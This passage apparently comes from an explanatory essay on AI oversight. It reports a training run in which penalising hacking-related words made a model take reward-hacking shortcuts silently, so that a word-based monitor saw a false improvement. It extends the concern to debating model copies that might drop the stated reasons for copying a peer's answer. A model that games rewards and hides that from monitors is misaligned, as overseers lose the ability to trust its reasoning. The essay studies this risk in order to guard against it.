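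*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage about these shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

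A rough calculation shows how misleading the wording had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the total grew by 26%, the model took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. The 26% describes features of the solutions, which may not track the number of shortcuts exactly. A monitor that searched for hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour probably got worse.

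The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was not visible, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions. It is weaker evidence about the share of shortcuts that were silent, because the passage Cheng quotes gives no figure for silent shortcuts in the comparison run.

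Nobody in this experiment trained copies to debate, so it doesn't show what such training would do, but it does suggest a risk. If a developer penalised museum copies for writing "I am taking B's answer because B sounds sure", the copies might learn to leave out the sentence and still take B's answer. A low score on CoT-Control, which tests whether models can follow rules about their reasoning, would not rule this out, because the training in Google's run changed the text without any instruction to the model.

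Rewards for good debating behavior, such as the one Zhu and colleagues gave for phrases that suggest engagement, could have a similar effect, as could rewards based on legibility scores or other measures of monitorability. These scores are useful for inspecting a model, but once they become part of its reward, a high score may reflect training to score well. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both the content of agents' messages and such scores out of the training signal.

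Developers can train copies of a model to debate better by rewarding only correct answers, as in the self-debate training on competition maths. This removes the direct pressure to sound careful, but it doesn't reward a copy for writing down what changed its answer. A developer would still have to test whether the messages account for the result.
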